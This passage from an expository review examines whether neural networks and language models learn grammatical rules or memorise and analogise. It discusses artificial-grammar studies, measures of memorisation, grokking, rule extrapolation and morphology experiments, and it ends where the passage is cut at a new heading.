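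Marcus's third objection was that the model translated syllables instead of learning a rule. He trained it on ABA sentences, then let it adapt to "wo fe wo". When he then presented "fe wo fe" and "fe wo wo", the model treated "fe wo fe" as more surprising, although it follows the ABA pattern, because the model had adapted to "wo" in third place. This test distinguishes translation from rule learning much better than another test with new syllables would. However, Marcus called the work preliminary and noted that nobody knew what infants would do with these sentences.

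Michiro Negishi represented syllables by numbers for features such as vowel height, instead of giving each syllable its own unit. The network then made larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus answered that an input unit that can take any value already behaves like a variable, because the network can copy the value to its output. Alhama and Zuidema find this unconvincing for a simple recurrent network, since its hidden units would distort the value before it reached the output.

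Critics claimed in 2005 that a network by Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale had not really learned the patterns. *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms* (2006) defends the network with an analysis of what it had learned. The network had learned to distinguish the patterns by using the near-identity of duplicate words, and it could do this even for sentences outside the range of its training examples.

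Twenty years after the infant study, Alhama and Zuidema judged the debate still unsettled. They noted that researchers had measured success in such different ways that their models were hard to compare, and that some models hadn't clearly succeeded. They also pointed out that the rule account is incomplete, because it doesn't explain how infants get from a few sentences to the right rule.

### Giving people and networks the same amount of training

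Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, raised a different problem. Earlier researchers had usually given networks far more examples than people receive, and the training and test strings sometimes overlapped substantially. Of the earlier studies they list, Cleeremans and colleagues used 60,000 strings, and only two studies used as few as about 1,000.

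They give a figure of 20,000 string presentations for Dienes, which fits the networks he trained on 20 strings up to 1,000 times each. But he also trained networks that saw the strings only six times, as his participants had, and those that used the letters on both sides of each position still predicted which strings people found difficult.

Alamia and colleagues tested 56 people on four grammars at three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks grammars by how powerful a machine must be to recognise their strings. Grammars A and B were finite-state. The other two paired letters across the halves of a string, for example P with T and N with H. The context-free grammar put the partners in reverse order, so PPN was followed by HTT. The context-sensitive grammar kept them in the same order, so PPN was followed by TTH. This same-order pairing makes it a biconditional grammar. The labels "context-free"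 and "context-sensitive" apply to languages with strings of unlimited length. The strings here had at most eight letters, so a large enough finite-state grammar could produce either language.

Each person learned one grammar. They classified 480 strings as correct or wrong, and each string turned green or red after their answer. Nobody mentioned rules until after these trials. Accuracy rose above chance for all four grammars. Nobody who had learned A or B could report the rules, but for each of the paired grammars, three people could, and they could also find the wrong letter in new strings. The task differs from Reber's because participants saw forbidden strings and received corrections.

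The researchers compared these people with two types of network. A feedforward network received the whole string at once, while a recurrent network received one letter at a time. Each network trained on up to 500 strings, shown once each, and then classified 200 new ones. For each grammar, the researchers tried many combinations of size, depth and learning rate, and kept the network of each type whose final accuracy was closest to people's. Some of the similarity between the networks' final scores and people's is therefore due to this selection, though both types were selected in the same way.

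On the paired grammars, the recurrent networks learned at a rate that Alamia and colleagues could not distinguish from people's, while the feedforward networks did worse. On grammar A, the recurrent networks differed somewhat from people, but less than the feedforward networks did. On grammar B, people and both types of network performed about equally well. The researchers then trained networks on eight more finite-state grammars. The recurrent networks always scored higher, but their lead shrank as the grammars became more complex.

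They suggest that recurrent networks best model explicit knowledge, since people knew more about the simpler grammar A than about B. Questionnaires about two finite-state grammars are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, particularly as nobody tested people on the other eight.

After about 10,000 training strings, both types of network scored about 75% on the paired grammars, so the recurrent networks' advantage there was mainly in learning from few examples. Even when people and networks see the same number of strings, their experience differs, because the networks started with random weights and the people already knew how to read and look for patterns. Language models, which researchers later tested on the same four grammars, don't start from scratch either.

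### Having a rule without stating it

Whether a network that passes the test has the rule depends on what having a rule means. Cleeremans and colleagues found that the activity patterns in a network with three hidden units fell into groups that matched the states in the grammar's diagram. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that a network with 15 hidden units classified strings just as well, but only two of the states clearly had a single group of their own. An experimenter could not have told from the accepted strings alone which network had states like the grammar's.

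Dienes suggests that people, like his networks, may obey rules without representing them as symbols, which would explain why people can't describe the rules. On this view, a network embodies a rule if its weights make it behave as the rule requires. Marcus would also require a means of representing variables and the relations between them. A network with such a means would show how a brain could carry out a rule, and would not be evidence against rules. Seidenberg and Elman, who had proposed a network of their own, replied that understanding a network's behaviour and the principles behind it matters more than what Marcus calls the network.

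The dispute over labels matters less when the competing explanations predict different answers. A learner that combines parts of training strings may accept VXMRX, and one that has only matched new syllables to old ones may find "fe wo fe" surprising. A learner that follows the rule should reject VXMRX and should not find "fe wo fe" surprising.

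## Language models trained on generated languages

Nobody can check a test string against all of a commercial language model's training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a grammar and training a model on strings generated from it. They then have a complete list of the training strings, as psychologists do when they run artificial-grammar experiments on people. They also know each string's probability under the grammar, so they can calculate how well a model could predict strings on average if it had learned the grammar perfectly and nothing else. If a model predicts its training strings better than that, it must have learned something about those particular strings.

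Most of the models in these experiments are Transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models. Unlike a recurrent network, a Transformer can access all the earlier tokens directly.

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 18 openly available models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on strings from ten generated languages. Each language has a probabilistic context-free grammar, in which symbols expand into other symbols until only digits or letters remain, and each expansion has a fixed probability.

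Two of these grammars differ only in their probabilities. Each string has 72 digits and results from 36 choices between two expansions. In the first grammar, both options always have a probability of 1/2, so every string has a probability of 1 in 2³⁶, or about 1 in 69 billion. The program will almost never produce the same string twice. In the second, one option always has a probability of 0.95, so the most common string has a probability of 0.95³⁶ and makes up about 16% of the output. The entropy of the language, which is the average surprisal of a string, is 36 bits for the first grammar and about 10 bits for the second.

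Repeated strings could easily end up in both the training and test lists, so Ghosh and colleagues put all copies of a string on the same list.

### Comparing a string with the same string left out

A model may predict a training string well because it memorised the string, or because it learned enough from the other strings to predict it. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish the two with a measure called contextual memorisation. In principle, this means training the model once with the string and once without it, and tracking the string's loss, which is lower when the model gives the string a higher probability. The lowest loss in the run without the string shows how well the model can predict it from the rest of the data. The string counts as memorised once its loss in the run that includes it falls below that level.

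An epoch is one pass through the training strings. If $L_{\text{in}}(s,e)$ is the loss of string $s$ after epoch $e$ when it is in the training list, and $L_{\text{out}}(s,e)$ is its loss when it is left out, the score is

$$\text{mem}(s,e) = \frac{\min_{e'} L_{\text{out}}(s,e') - L_{\text{in}}(s,e)}{\min_{e'} L_{\text{out}}(s,e')}$$

and it is zero until the string counts as memorised. Suppose a string's loss never falls below 0.50 when the model trains without it, but falls to 0.40 when the model trains with it. The score is (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 0.2. Retraining for every string is expensive, so the researchers usually estimated the left-out loss from test strings that were about as frequent.

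Another measure uses a fixed threshold, counting a string as memorised when its loss falls below a preset number, such as 0.2. Counterfactual memorisation also compares the two training runs, but at the same epoch instead of at the best epoch of the run without the string. The invented figures below show how the measures can give different results.

| | Familiar but hard string | Same string, earlier in training | Easily predicted string |
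|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when included | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss when left out, same epoch | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Loss when left out, best epoch | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Memorised by a fixed threshold of 0.2? | no | no | yes |
| Memorised by the counterfactual measure? | yes (0.27) | yes (0.08) | no |
| Memorised by the contextual measure? | yes (0.20) | no | no |

In the second column, the model already predicts the string slightly better because it has seen it, but it could have reached that level without the string. The contextual measure is therefore stricter, and its score cannot exceed the counterfactual score.

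The measures also disagreed in practice. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on the low-entropy language and followed three strings of different frequency. Under one measure, with a threshold of 0.2, the most frequent string counted as memorised after 6 epochs, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. The other two measures reversed the order. A frequent string shares more of its expansions with other strings, so the model can predict it fairly well without seeing it, and must predict it even better before it counts as memorised under these two measures.

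A fixed threshold can also misclassify predictable text as memorised. The researchers took 10,000 passages that the model Pythia-1B had reproduced from its training data and gave them to OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different collection. OLMo-1B reproduced 38.5% of them at least as accurately. Some passages were lists of consecutive numbers, which any capable model could continue. But others came from the Bible and from a standard software licence, which are probably in both collections, so OLMo-1B may have memorised them too. A generated language avoids this uncertainty about whether a model has seen the text before.

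Contextual memorisation, however, doesn't distinguish learning rules from learning fragments. A model trained without a string can still learn its pairs and triples from other strings, which lowers the left-out loss just as knowledge of the rules would. The measure therefore detects memory for a particular string but not memory for its parts, which the broader definition of memorisation includes. Ghosh and colleagues also found that adding a single string to the training list made the model better at predicting test strings with a similar structure. The benefit was smaller for less similar strings, and sometimes the added string made predictions worse.

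### Memorisation at the point of best learning

Ghosh and colleagues next asked whether a model can learn a language as well as possible without memorising any training strings. They looked at the epoch with the lowest average loss on the test strings. By both the contextual and counterfactual measures, the model had by then memorised nearly all the training strings of the high-entropy language and a sizeable share of those of the low-entropy language. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, it had memorised none of the high-entropy strings and almost all of the low-entropy ones. They conclude that a model can't learn a language as well as possible without some memorisation.

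A model usually predicts the strings it trained on somewhat better than new ones, and the contextual measure counts a string as memorised if its loss is even slightly below the best loss achieved when that string is left out of training. The share of memorised strings can therefore be close to 100% while each string's score is low. The training conditions also encouraged memorisation, since models with billions of parameters were trained on only 16 to 1,024 strings for up to 50 passes. With more training strings, contextual memorisation fell and the models learned the language better, although more strings passed the fixed threshold.

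Some of this memorisation was also unnecessary. After each epoch, the researchers calculated the share of test strings whose loss had risen and temporarily removed the same share of training strings, starting with those with the lowest loss. This reduced contextual memorisation and made performance more even across the test strings, and the average loss was similar to or lower than in ordinary training.

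One objection is that the test strings were no longer fully held out, because they influenced which strings the model trained on. When the researchers repeated the experiment using a separate set of strings to guide the choice of training strings, memorisation was about as low as before, or lower, though performance was slightly less even.

### Measuring memory in bits

If the grammar gives every allowed string the same probability, researchers can calculate how much knowing the rules could help without retraining the model. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built a language of 60 tokens split evenly into six categories, called A, B, C, D, E and U. Each string contains one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, with a U token before or after them.

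The five tokens from A to E form the core of the string, and there are 100,000 possible cores. The researchers trained small Transformers from scratch on 50,000 cores and held out another 5,000 for testing. Each core can combine with any one of ten U tokens in either of two positions, making 20 strings per core and a million training strings in total.

A model that knows nothing about the language gives all 60 tokens the same probability at each of the six positions. A model that knows the rule perfectly, but not which cores were in training, has to choose between two positions for U and then among ten tokens six times. The surprisals are

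$$6\log_2 60 = 35.44 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2(2 \times 10^6) = 20.93 \text{ bits}$$

Knowing the rule can therefore save 14.51 bits per string. If the model saves more than that on average on familiar strings, it must have some memory of which strings it saw.

No model can average less than 20.93 bits over all two million allowed strings, because they are equally probable. A model can make familiar strings less surprising only by making others more surprising. The possible gain is small because half the cores are in the training list. A model that had memorised the list perfectly and gave all its strings equal probability would average 19.93 bits on those strings, only one bit less than a model that had learned only the rule. But it would give held-out strings zero probability, so their surprisal would be infinite. Memorisation should therefore be much easier to detect from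 the rise in surprisal on held-out strings than from the fall on familiar ones.

Wang and colleagues trained three models of different sizes for a million steps of 128 strings each, so each model saw the whole list 128 times. Early in training, the surprisal of familiar and held-out strings fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three models. The models differed later in training. The last column of the table shows the average percentage of familiar strings to which a model assigned lower surprisal than to a held-out string, where 50% means no preference.

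| Model | Later in training | Familiar strings preferred, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 numbers per token | Both kinds of string stay near 20.93 bits | a little over 50% |
| 2 layers, 32 numbers per token | Familiar strings fall below 20.93 bits and held-out ones rise above it | about 88% |
| 4 layers, 64 numbers per token | The gap grows most, with a large rise for held-out strings | nearly 100% |

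The larger models generalised first, then partly lost the ability as they memorised the training list. The researchers repeated the experiment twice with different cores and starting weights and found the same pattern.

The results show that knowledge of pairs or categories came before memory for whole cores, but not that the models learned the rule before they learned fragments. Each of the 100 possible pairs of an A and a B token occurs in about 500 training cores, and the same is true of the other neighbouring categories, so a learner that stored only how often each token followed each other token would also need about 20.93 bits for a held-out string. The order of learning fits what Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found in a recurrent network, whose predictions depended on longer and longer runs of letters as training went on.

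Another experiment by Wang and colleagues came closer to separating learning categories from memorising pairs. In this language, tokens from category M always precede tokens from N, and tokens from P always precede tokens from Q. Each of the 5,000 possible pairs occurred only once in the data, so the pairs in the test strings were new. The researchers measured the total probability that a model gave to all 50 N tokens after an M token. But about 40 of those N tokens had followed the same M token in training, so a model that had memorised those pairs would also score highly. The probability of the held-out pair would have been a better test.

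The researchers also tested the models on artificial tokens, which were not in any pairs the models could have memorised. A Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for the M tokens and, separately, for the P tokens, then created artificial tokens along the line between the two averages. Within 300 to 550 training steps, the models predicted N after artificial tokens near the M average and Q after those near the P average, and the predictions changed smoothly in between. This result is better evidence that the models learned categories than their scores with real tokens are.

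The pattern later disappeared in the largest model. The model gave N tokens a very low probability even after the exact average of the M tokens, but still usually predicted the right category after real M tokens. An experimenter who tested only real tokens would have missed most of this change.

### Whether generalisation or memorisation comes first

Wang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models memorise until they run out of capacity and only then begin to generalise. To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained Transformers on random sequences of tokens, which contain nothing to generalise. The amount a model memorised grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

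They then trained models on ordinary text, where a model can both memorise and generalise. To separate the two, they compared each model with a reference model that had trained on far more text. The reference model stands in for general knowledge of the language, as the grammar does in Wang and colleagues' calculation. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives a text and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability from the reference model, the text's memorisation is

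$$\log_2 \frac{\max(p,\ p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}}$$

For example, if the reference model gives a text a probability of 2⁻³⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻²⁰, the trained model has memorised 10 bits.

Models memorised much of their training set when it was small enough to fit within their capacity. When the set was too large, memorisation fell and the models began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every text separately has to share information between texts, which leads to generalisation. With enough data, models completed passages from their training text no more often than passages from new text, so successful completions were no longer evidence of memorisation.

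The two groups mostly compared different things. Morris and colleagues compared separate models, each trained for a long time on a different amount of data, while Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training. A model might generalise early, memorise later because it has the capacity, and look like a memoriser by the time Morris and colleagues would have measured it.

The order can also depend on which process is faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small Transformers on division in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. With the prime 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. The researchers trained the models on half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half. They also measured how long each model took to memorise an equally large set of problems with random answers.

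The smaller models that could learn the task generalised faster than they could have memorised, and got the training and test problems right at about the same time. Larger models did both faster, but memorisation sped up more. Beyond a certain size, they memorised the training problems first and solved the new ones only later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye predicted that this delay would begin at the model size where memorising and generalising took equal time. Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of .988, although the predictions were typically 48% too high. They haven't tested grammars, but their results suggest we shouldn't expect memorisation and generalisation to occur in the same order for every model and task.

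Capacity seems to affect how much a model eventually memorises. Wang and colleagues' three models have roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters, judging by their layers and width. Recording which half of the 100,000 cores was in training takes about 100,000 bits. Morris and colleagues found a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, while Song and Ye found only 0.785 for their own models. At these rates, the smallest model could store at most 7% of that information, the middle one between about a quarter and all of it, and the largest all of it. This rough estimate matches the strength of the models' eventual preference for familiar strings. But the largest model had enough capacity for all the information from the start and still generalised before it memorised, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it generalised.

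### Prompts that break one of two rules

A held-out string from the same grammar usually resembles the training strings in many ways. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) instead used prompts that no training string could begin with. They trained models on languages with two rules, gave them prompts that already broke one, and checked whether the completed string obeyed the other. They call this rule extrapolation.

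In one language, each string is one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. The prompt bbaab already breaks the rule about order, but a model can still make the numbers equal by adding one a.

The grammar gives the prompt bbaab a probability of zero, so the probability of any next letter is undefined. Two models could give every allowed string the same probability and still complete bbaab differently. Mészáros and colleagues argue that an ideal learner should prefer the simplest explanation of its training strings. They give each explanation an initial weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its predictions. Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so the weighting is a standard for judging models rather than a practical method. By that standard, keeping to the remaining rule is reasonable if a simple explanation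 treats the two rules separately.

The study compared Transformers with several other architectures. The LSTM is a recurrent network that controls what it keeps in memory, and the xLSTM is a newer version. Mamba also reads a string step by step but selects what to carry forward differently. The table shows how often the completed strings obeyed the remaining rule, averaged over five training runs. Chance is the score of a model that picks each token at random.

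| Remaining rule | Rule the prompt breaks | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Start with b | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| Equally many a's and b's | a's before b's | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Round brackets paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
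| Equally many a's, b's and c's | a's before b's before c's | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

No architecture was best throughout. The Transformer did well with brackets and equal numbers, but badly when it had to produce an even number of a's. It managed an even number after only 39% and 16% of ordinary prompts in the first two languages, so extrapolation wasn't the main problem. Its average loss on ordinary test strings was still almost the same as the LSTM's, at 0.277 against 0.276 in the first language. A model can therefore have low surprisal on held-out strings and still often break the rule.

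The scores somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers report the highest accuracy each model reached during training and count only completions that the model ended itself. The ranking also depends on how a model chooses its next token. These scores come from always choosing the most probable token, but when the models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, the LSTM did best overall.

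The 66% for equal numbers of a's and b's also needs a better baseline than random letters. The training list contained all 128 allowed strings of up to 256 letters, so there were no ordinary strings of those lengths left to hold out. The researchers tested the models on all 256 possible prompts of eight letters. Only five of these can become allowed strings. The other 251 break down as follows:

| Letters in the prompt | Number of prompts | What the model has to do |
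|---|---|---|
| Equally many a's and b's | 69 | Stop at once |
| More a's than b's | 89 | Add b's |
| More b's than a's | 93 | Add a's |

A model that always stopped immediately would score 27.5%, and a simple linear model that did so got exactly that score. Mamba's 30% is barely better than this, although it is about twice the chance level. A model that added any missing b's, but never any missing a's, would score 63%, close to the Transformer's average. Every training string ends in b's, so adding b's departs far less from training than adding a's does. A separate score for prompts that need more a's would show much more clearly whether a model had learned that the numbers of a's and b's must be equal.

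Mészáros and colleagues also tracked how a Transformer learned this language. It first came to favour strings with all the a's before the b's, whether or not there were equal numbers of each, and only later narrowed these to strings with equal numbers. They attribute this order to the relative simplicity of the rules. Knowledge of fragments would produce the same order, because a learner can keep the a's before the b's just by avoiding the pair ba, but has to count to match their numbers.

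### Later tests outside the training range

Later researchers have made test strings differ from training strings in other ways. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, created 96 artificial languages that differed in word order. They trained models on short sentences and tested them on longer ones. Models generalised to longer sentences more easily when the language had a word order common in human languages. The differences between languages were also clearer on longer sentences than on new short ones, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed part of the effect.

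The conclusion can depend on how far the test items are from the training data. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) applies the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. It discusses small Transformers, trained on numerical problems, that performed well within their training range and slightly outside it but much worse further away. A test just beyond the training range could therefore suggest that a model had learned a general rule when it had only learned something that worked close to that range.

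Models trained on examples that fit two rules can also differ in which rule they learn. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 Transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. For a simple sentence such as "The dog will sleep", moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "The dog that can bark will sleep", the first rule wrongly moves "can", while the main-clause rule correctly moves "will". The training sentences fitted both rules, and all 79 models reached perfect accuracy on sentences of that kind. When the researchers tested them on sentences that distinguish the rules, the models split into two groups, one following each rule.

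## Rules or analogies in models trained on natural language

A model trained on ordinary English may treat each word like the words it resembles instead of using a general rule. To test for this, researchers need held-out items, but they didn't write the grammar of English and usually can't search all of a model's training data, so they invent words. The psychologist Jean Berko did this in 1958, when she showed that English speakers who hear "That is a wug" know that two of them are wugs.

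A learner can't have memorised the plural of a newly invented word, but it may know the plurals of similar words. Someone who adds -s to nouns will give the plural of "wug" as "wugs", and so will someone who has no rule and copies the plurals of bug, mug and rug. Rules and analogies predict the same answer for a regular pattern like this, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the learner used. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Greek word endings, cites evidence that language models also sometimes inflect a frequent real word instead of the invented one.

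### Adjectives with two possible nouns

Researchers need a pattern with exceptions to tell whether a model uses rules or analogies. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses the English suffixes -ity and -ness, which turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in -ish always take -ness, as in selfishness, and those in -able mostly take -ity. Adjectives in -ive and -ous are much less predictable.

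They tested GPT-J, a language model with about six billion parameters, because its training text, the Pile, is public. They could therefore train two cognitive models on the same adjectives and nouns. The rule-based model forms rules from sounds that words share, such as "adjectives in -tive take -ity". It scores each rule for reliability and applies the most reliable one that fits. The analogical model stores every adjective with its noun. It then adds up the support for each suffix, giving more weight to stored adjectives that resemble the new one, much like the similarity sum that Bailey and Pothos used for people. One version of each model counted every noun once, and the other counted every occurrence.

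The researchers then generated 50 adjectives for each ending, such as cormasive and momogorous, and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They treated the noun that GPT-J gave the higher probability as its choice, and repeated the test with 12 prompts. The last four columns of the table show how often each cognitive model made the same choice as GPT-J.

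| Ending | Nouns in the Pile, -ity / -ness | Rules, nouns counted once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, nouns counted once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

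For -able and -ish, both cognitive models always chose the usual suffix, so they matched GPT-J equally well. For the other two endings, the analogical model that counted every occurrence matched GPT-J best.

For the invented adjective pepulative, the rule-based model predicts pepulativity because -ity is the most reliable suffix after -tive. Most stored adjectives in -lative also take -ity (88 nouns in -ity against 27 in -ness). But manipulative is especially similar to pepulative, and manipulativeness occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, against 26 for manipulativity. The analogical model therefore predicts pepulativeness when it counts every occurrence. GPT-J also predicts pepulativeness.

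The evidence for analogy is weaker than the ranking suggests. For -ive, the best analogical model was only 2.6 percentage points ahead of the best rule-based one, a difference that was not statistically significant. When both models counted each noun once, the rule-based model matched GPT-J better for both endings. The analogical model therefore did better only when it counted every occurrence of each noun, and even then it disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of choices.

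Experiments with Spanish verbs also suggest that the training data can affect whether a model relies on analogy. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports that Transformers' choices for invented verbs depended on resemblance to known verbs when 10% of the training verbs followed an irregular pattern, the most realistic proportion tested. It found no such effect when 90% did.

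### Whether frequent words count for more

GPT-J might still use rules for regular endings and analogies only for the rest, as some linguists have proposed for people. In such theories, a speaker who knows the rule doesn't need to store *selfishness*, so the word's frequency shouldn't matter.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They measured how much higher GPT-J's log probability was for that noun than for the other, and compared nouns that occur at most ten times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. For all ten adjective endings and every prompt tested, GPT-J more strongly favoured the noun it had seen when that noun was frequent. The effect of frequency was largest for endings that often take either suffix, and how evenly an ending was split between the two suffixes accounted for 75% of the variance in the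 effect.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for any of these endings. This follows only if a learner that has a rule doesn't also store the words the rule produces. There is little reason to expect a language model not to store them, since it is trained to predict which words occur. Wang and colleagues' larger models memorised their training strings after they had generalised. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J remembers individual nouns, but the evidence about how it treats new words comes from the invented adjectives.

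People seem less influenced by how often a particular word occurs. When 22 English speakers judged the same invented adjectives, the analogical model that counted each noun once matched them best, agreeing with the majority on 76% of adjectives in -ive and 64% of those in -ous. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, on only 44% and 40%. The comparison with GPT-4 is less direct because the researchers couldn't see its probabilities and had to prompt it to choose a noun. Both models are much weaker than current ones.

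### Comparing models word by word

Psychologists balanced their test strings to make cues such as similarity useless. Balancing requires a correct answer for each string, and a made-up adjective such as cormasive doesn't have one, since both cormasivity and cormasiveness are possible nouns. Hofmann and colleagues instead left the cues in place and worked out what each account predicts for each word, much as Dienes compared his models with people string by string. Only words on which the predictions differ can help separate the accounts, and there were many of these, since the rule-based and analogical models agreed on only 54% of the adjectives in -ive and -ous.

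This method can only rank the models a researcher includes. A rule-based model that combined several rules, instead of applying only the most reliable one, might have matched GPT-J better than either model tested. The method also requires access to the training data or a good substitute.

### A new verb with no familiar meaning

Another approach keeps the rule the same and varies how much an invented word resembles known ones. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) did this with the verb *blorked*. They taught people and models which nouns could be its subject and object in active sentences ("The … has always blorked the …"), then tested them on passive ones ("The … has always been blorked by the …"). A learner that knows how English forms the passive can work out where the nouns go without knowing what *blorked* means.

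In the first experiment, the subjects were white things and the objects red things, a combination that fits no known English verb. In the second, the subjects were buildings and the objects vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as shelter. People were about as accurate with passive sentences as with active ones in both experiments. All the models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, did worse with passives.

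The third experiment used people as subjects and drinks as objects, as in sentences with the verbs "drink" or "sip". Some models now did as well with passives as with actives, and Llama 3.2 1B did better with passives. The rule was the same in all three experiments, so this success probably depended on the resemblance to known verbs.

The comparison with people is not entirely even. People had practised on known verbs, including a few in the passive, and saw more passives of known verbs during the test. The models learned "blorked" through fine-tuning on active sentences alone. Wilson and Frank also excluded 38 of their 118 participants, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern well enough.

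### Slow learning that looks human

People take longer to learn complicated systems of word endings, and a language model that did the same might seem to learn in the same way. Tosolini and Blevins (*Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages*, 2025) tested this with artificial languages that had 2,000 verbs and between one and 64 verb classes. Each class had its own endings, as Spanish -ar and -er verbs do. They either trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch or fine-tuned the English version, then checked whether it gave a correct sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with a wrong verb ending.

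Models learned languages with more classes more slowly. With one class, a model trained from scratch on 100 sentences chose the ending that agreed with the subject 76% of the time for verbs it had seen. With 64 classes, it needed 10,000 sentences to do about as well. After a million sentences, accuracy on these verbs was at least 97.5% for every number of classes. But the models were less accurate with new verbs, and the gap grew with the number of classes.

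The new verbs are a fair test of agreement because no two classes share an ending, so a learner that knew which endings go with "I" and which with "they" could choose correctly without knowing the verb's class. The lower accuracy suggests that the models had partly memorised endings with particular verbs, although they may also have had trouble recognising an ending if the software split a new verb in an unhelpful place. The models had done more than memorise, since their accuracy on new verbs improved with more training.

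In another test, the models had to choose between endings from different classes. They scored 50% on new verbs, but this says nothing about rule learning because nobody could know the class of a verb they had never seen. The more informative condition gave them one correct sentence with the new verb first. Models trained from scratch still scored about 50%, while fine-tuned ones reached about 68% after little training. Tosolini and Blevins attribute the 68% to copying, because the correct verb form was identical to the one in the example about a sixth of the time. But a model that copied in those cases and guessed in the rest would score

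$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{5}{6}\times\frac{1}{2} = 58\%$$

so copying of this kind explains less than half of the improvement over chance.

The study covers only one small model and uses languages that have no meaning. In Wilson and Frank's third experiment, meaning seemed to help models with a new verb.

### Tracing a rule through the weights

A model's answers may not reveal how it arrived at them, so Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, looked at its weights instead. They studied the German words for "the", which depend on the gender of the noun and its grammatical case, meaning its role in the sentence. Several combinations share the same word:

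| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject) | der | das | die |
| Accusative (direct object) | den | das | die |
| Dative (indirect object) | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive (possession) | des | des | der |

The researchers hid the article in a sentence and calculated how training would change the model's weights to make a different article more likely. From many such sentences, they extracted one direction of change for each swap of articles, such as der to die in the feminine genitive. They trained this direction to leave other combinations of gender and case alone, then moved the model's weights slightly in that direction and checked which articles became more likely.

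German uses the article der in both the feminine genitive and the masculine nominative. If a model stored a separate rule for each combination of gender and case, changing the article it predicts in the feminine genitive should not affect the masculine nominative. In GermanBERT, one of six models tested, a change trained to replace der with die in the feminine genitive raised the probability of die by 1.85 percentage points there and by 0.66 points in the masculine nominative, where die is wrong. Many other changes spread in similar ways, though some of the spread followed gender or case.

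The researchers also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. For swaps between the same two articles in different grammatical settings, the highest overlap averaged 75% to 90% across the models, depending on the articles. For swaps that involved different articles, it averaged 39%.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. But a model could use gender and case to choose an article, then use the same weights to produce "der" whenever the rules require it. Changing those weights would affect "der" in every setting and produce the same overlap. The results are therefore evidence against completely separate rules for each combination of gender and case, but much weaker evidence that the model has memorised particular phrases.

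Their method can also miss rules that don't correspond to a single direction of change. Most of the effects were smaller than one percentage point. The two models that normally predict text from left to right needed an added component to use the words after the article. One of them, a LLaMA model with 3.2 billion parameters, was the largest tested and showed less spread to unrelated settings. Larger models may therefore behave differently.

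### Evidence that models do learn rules

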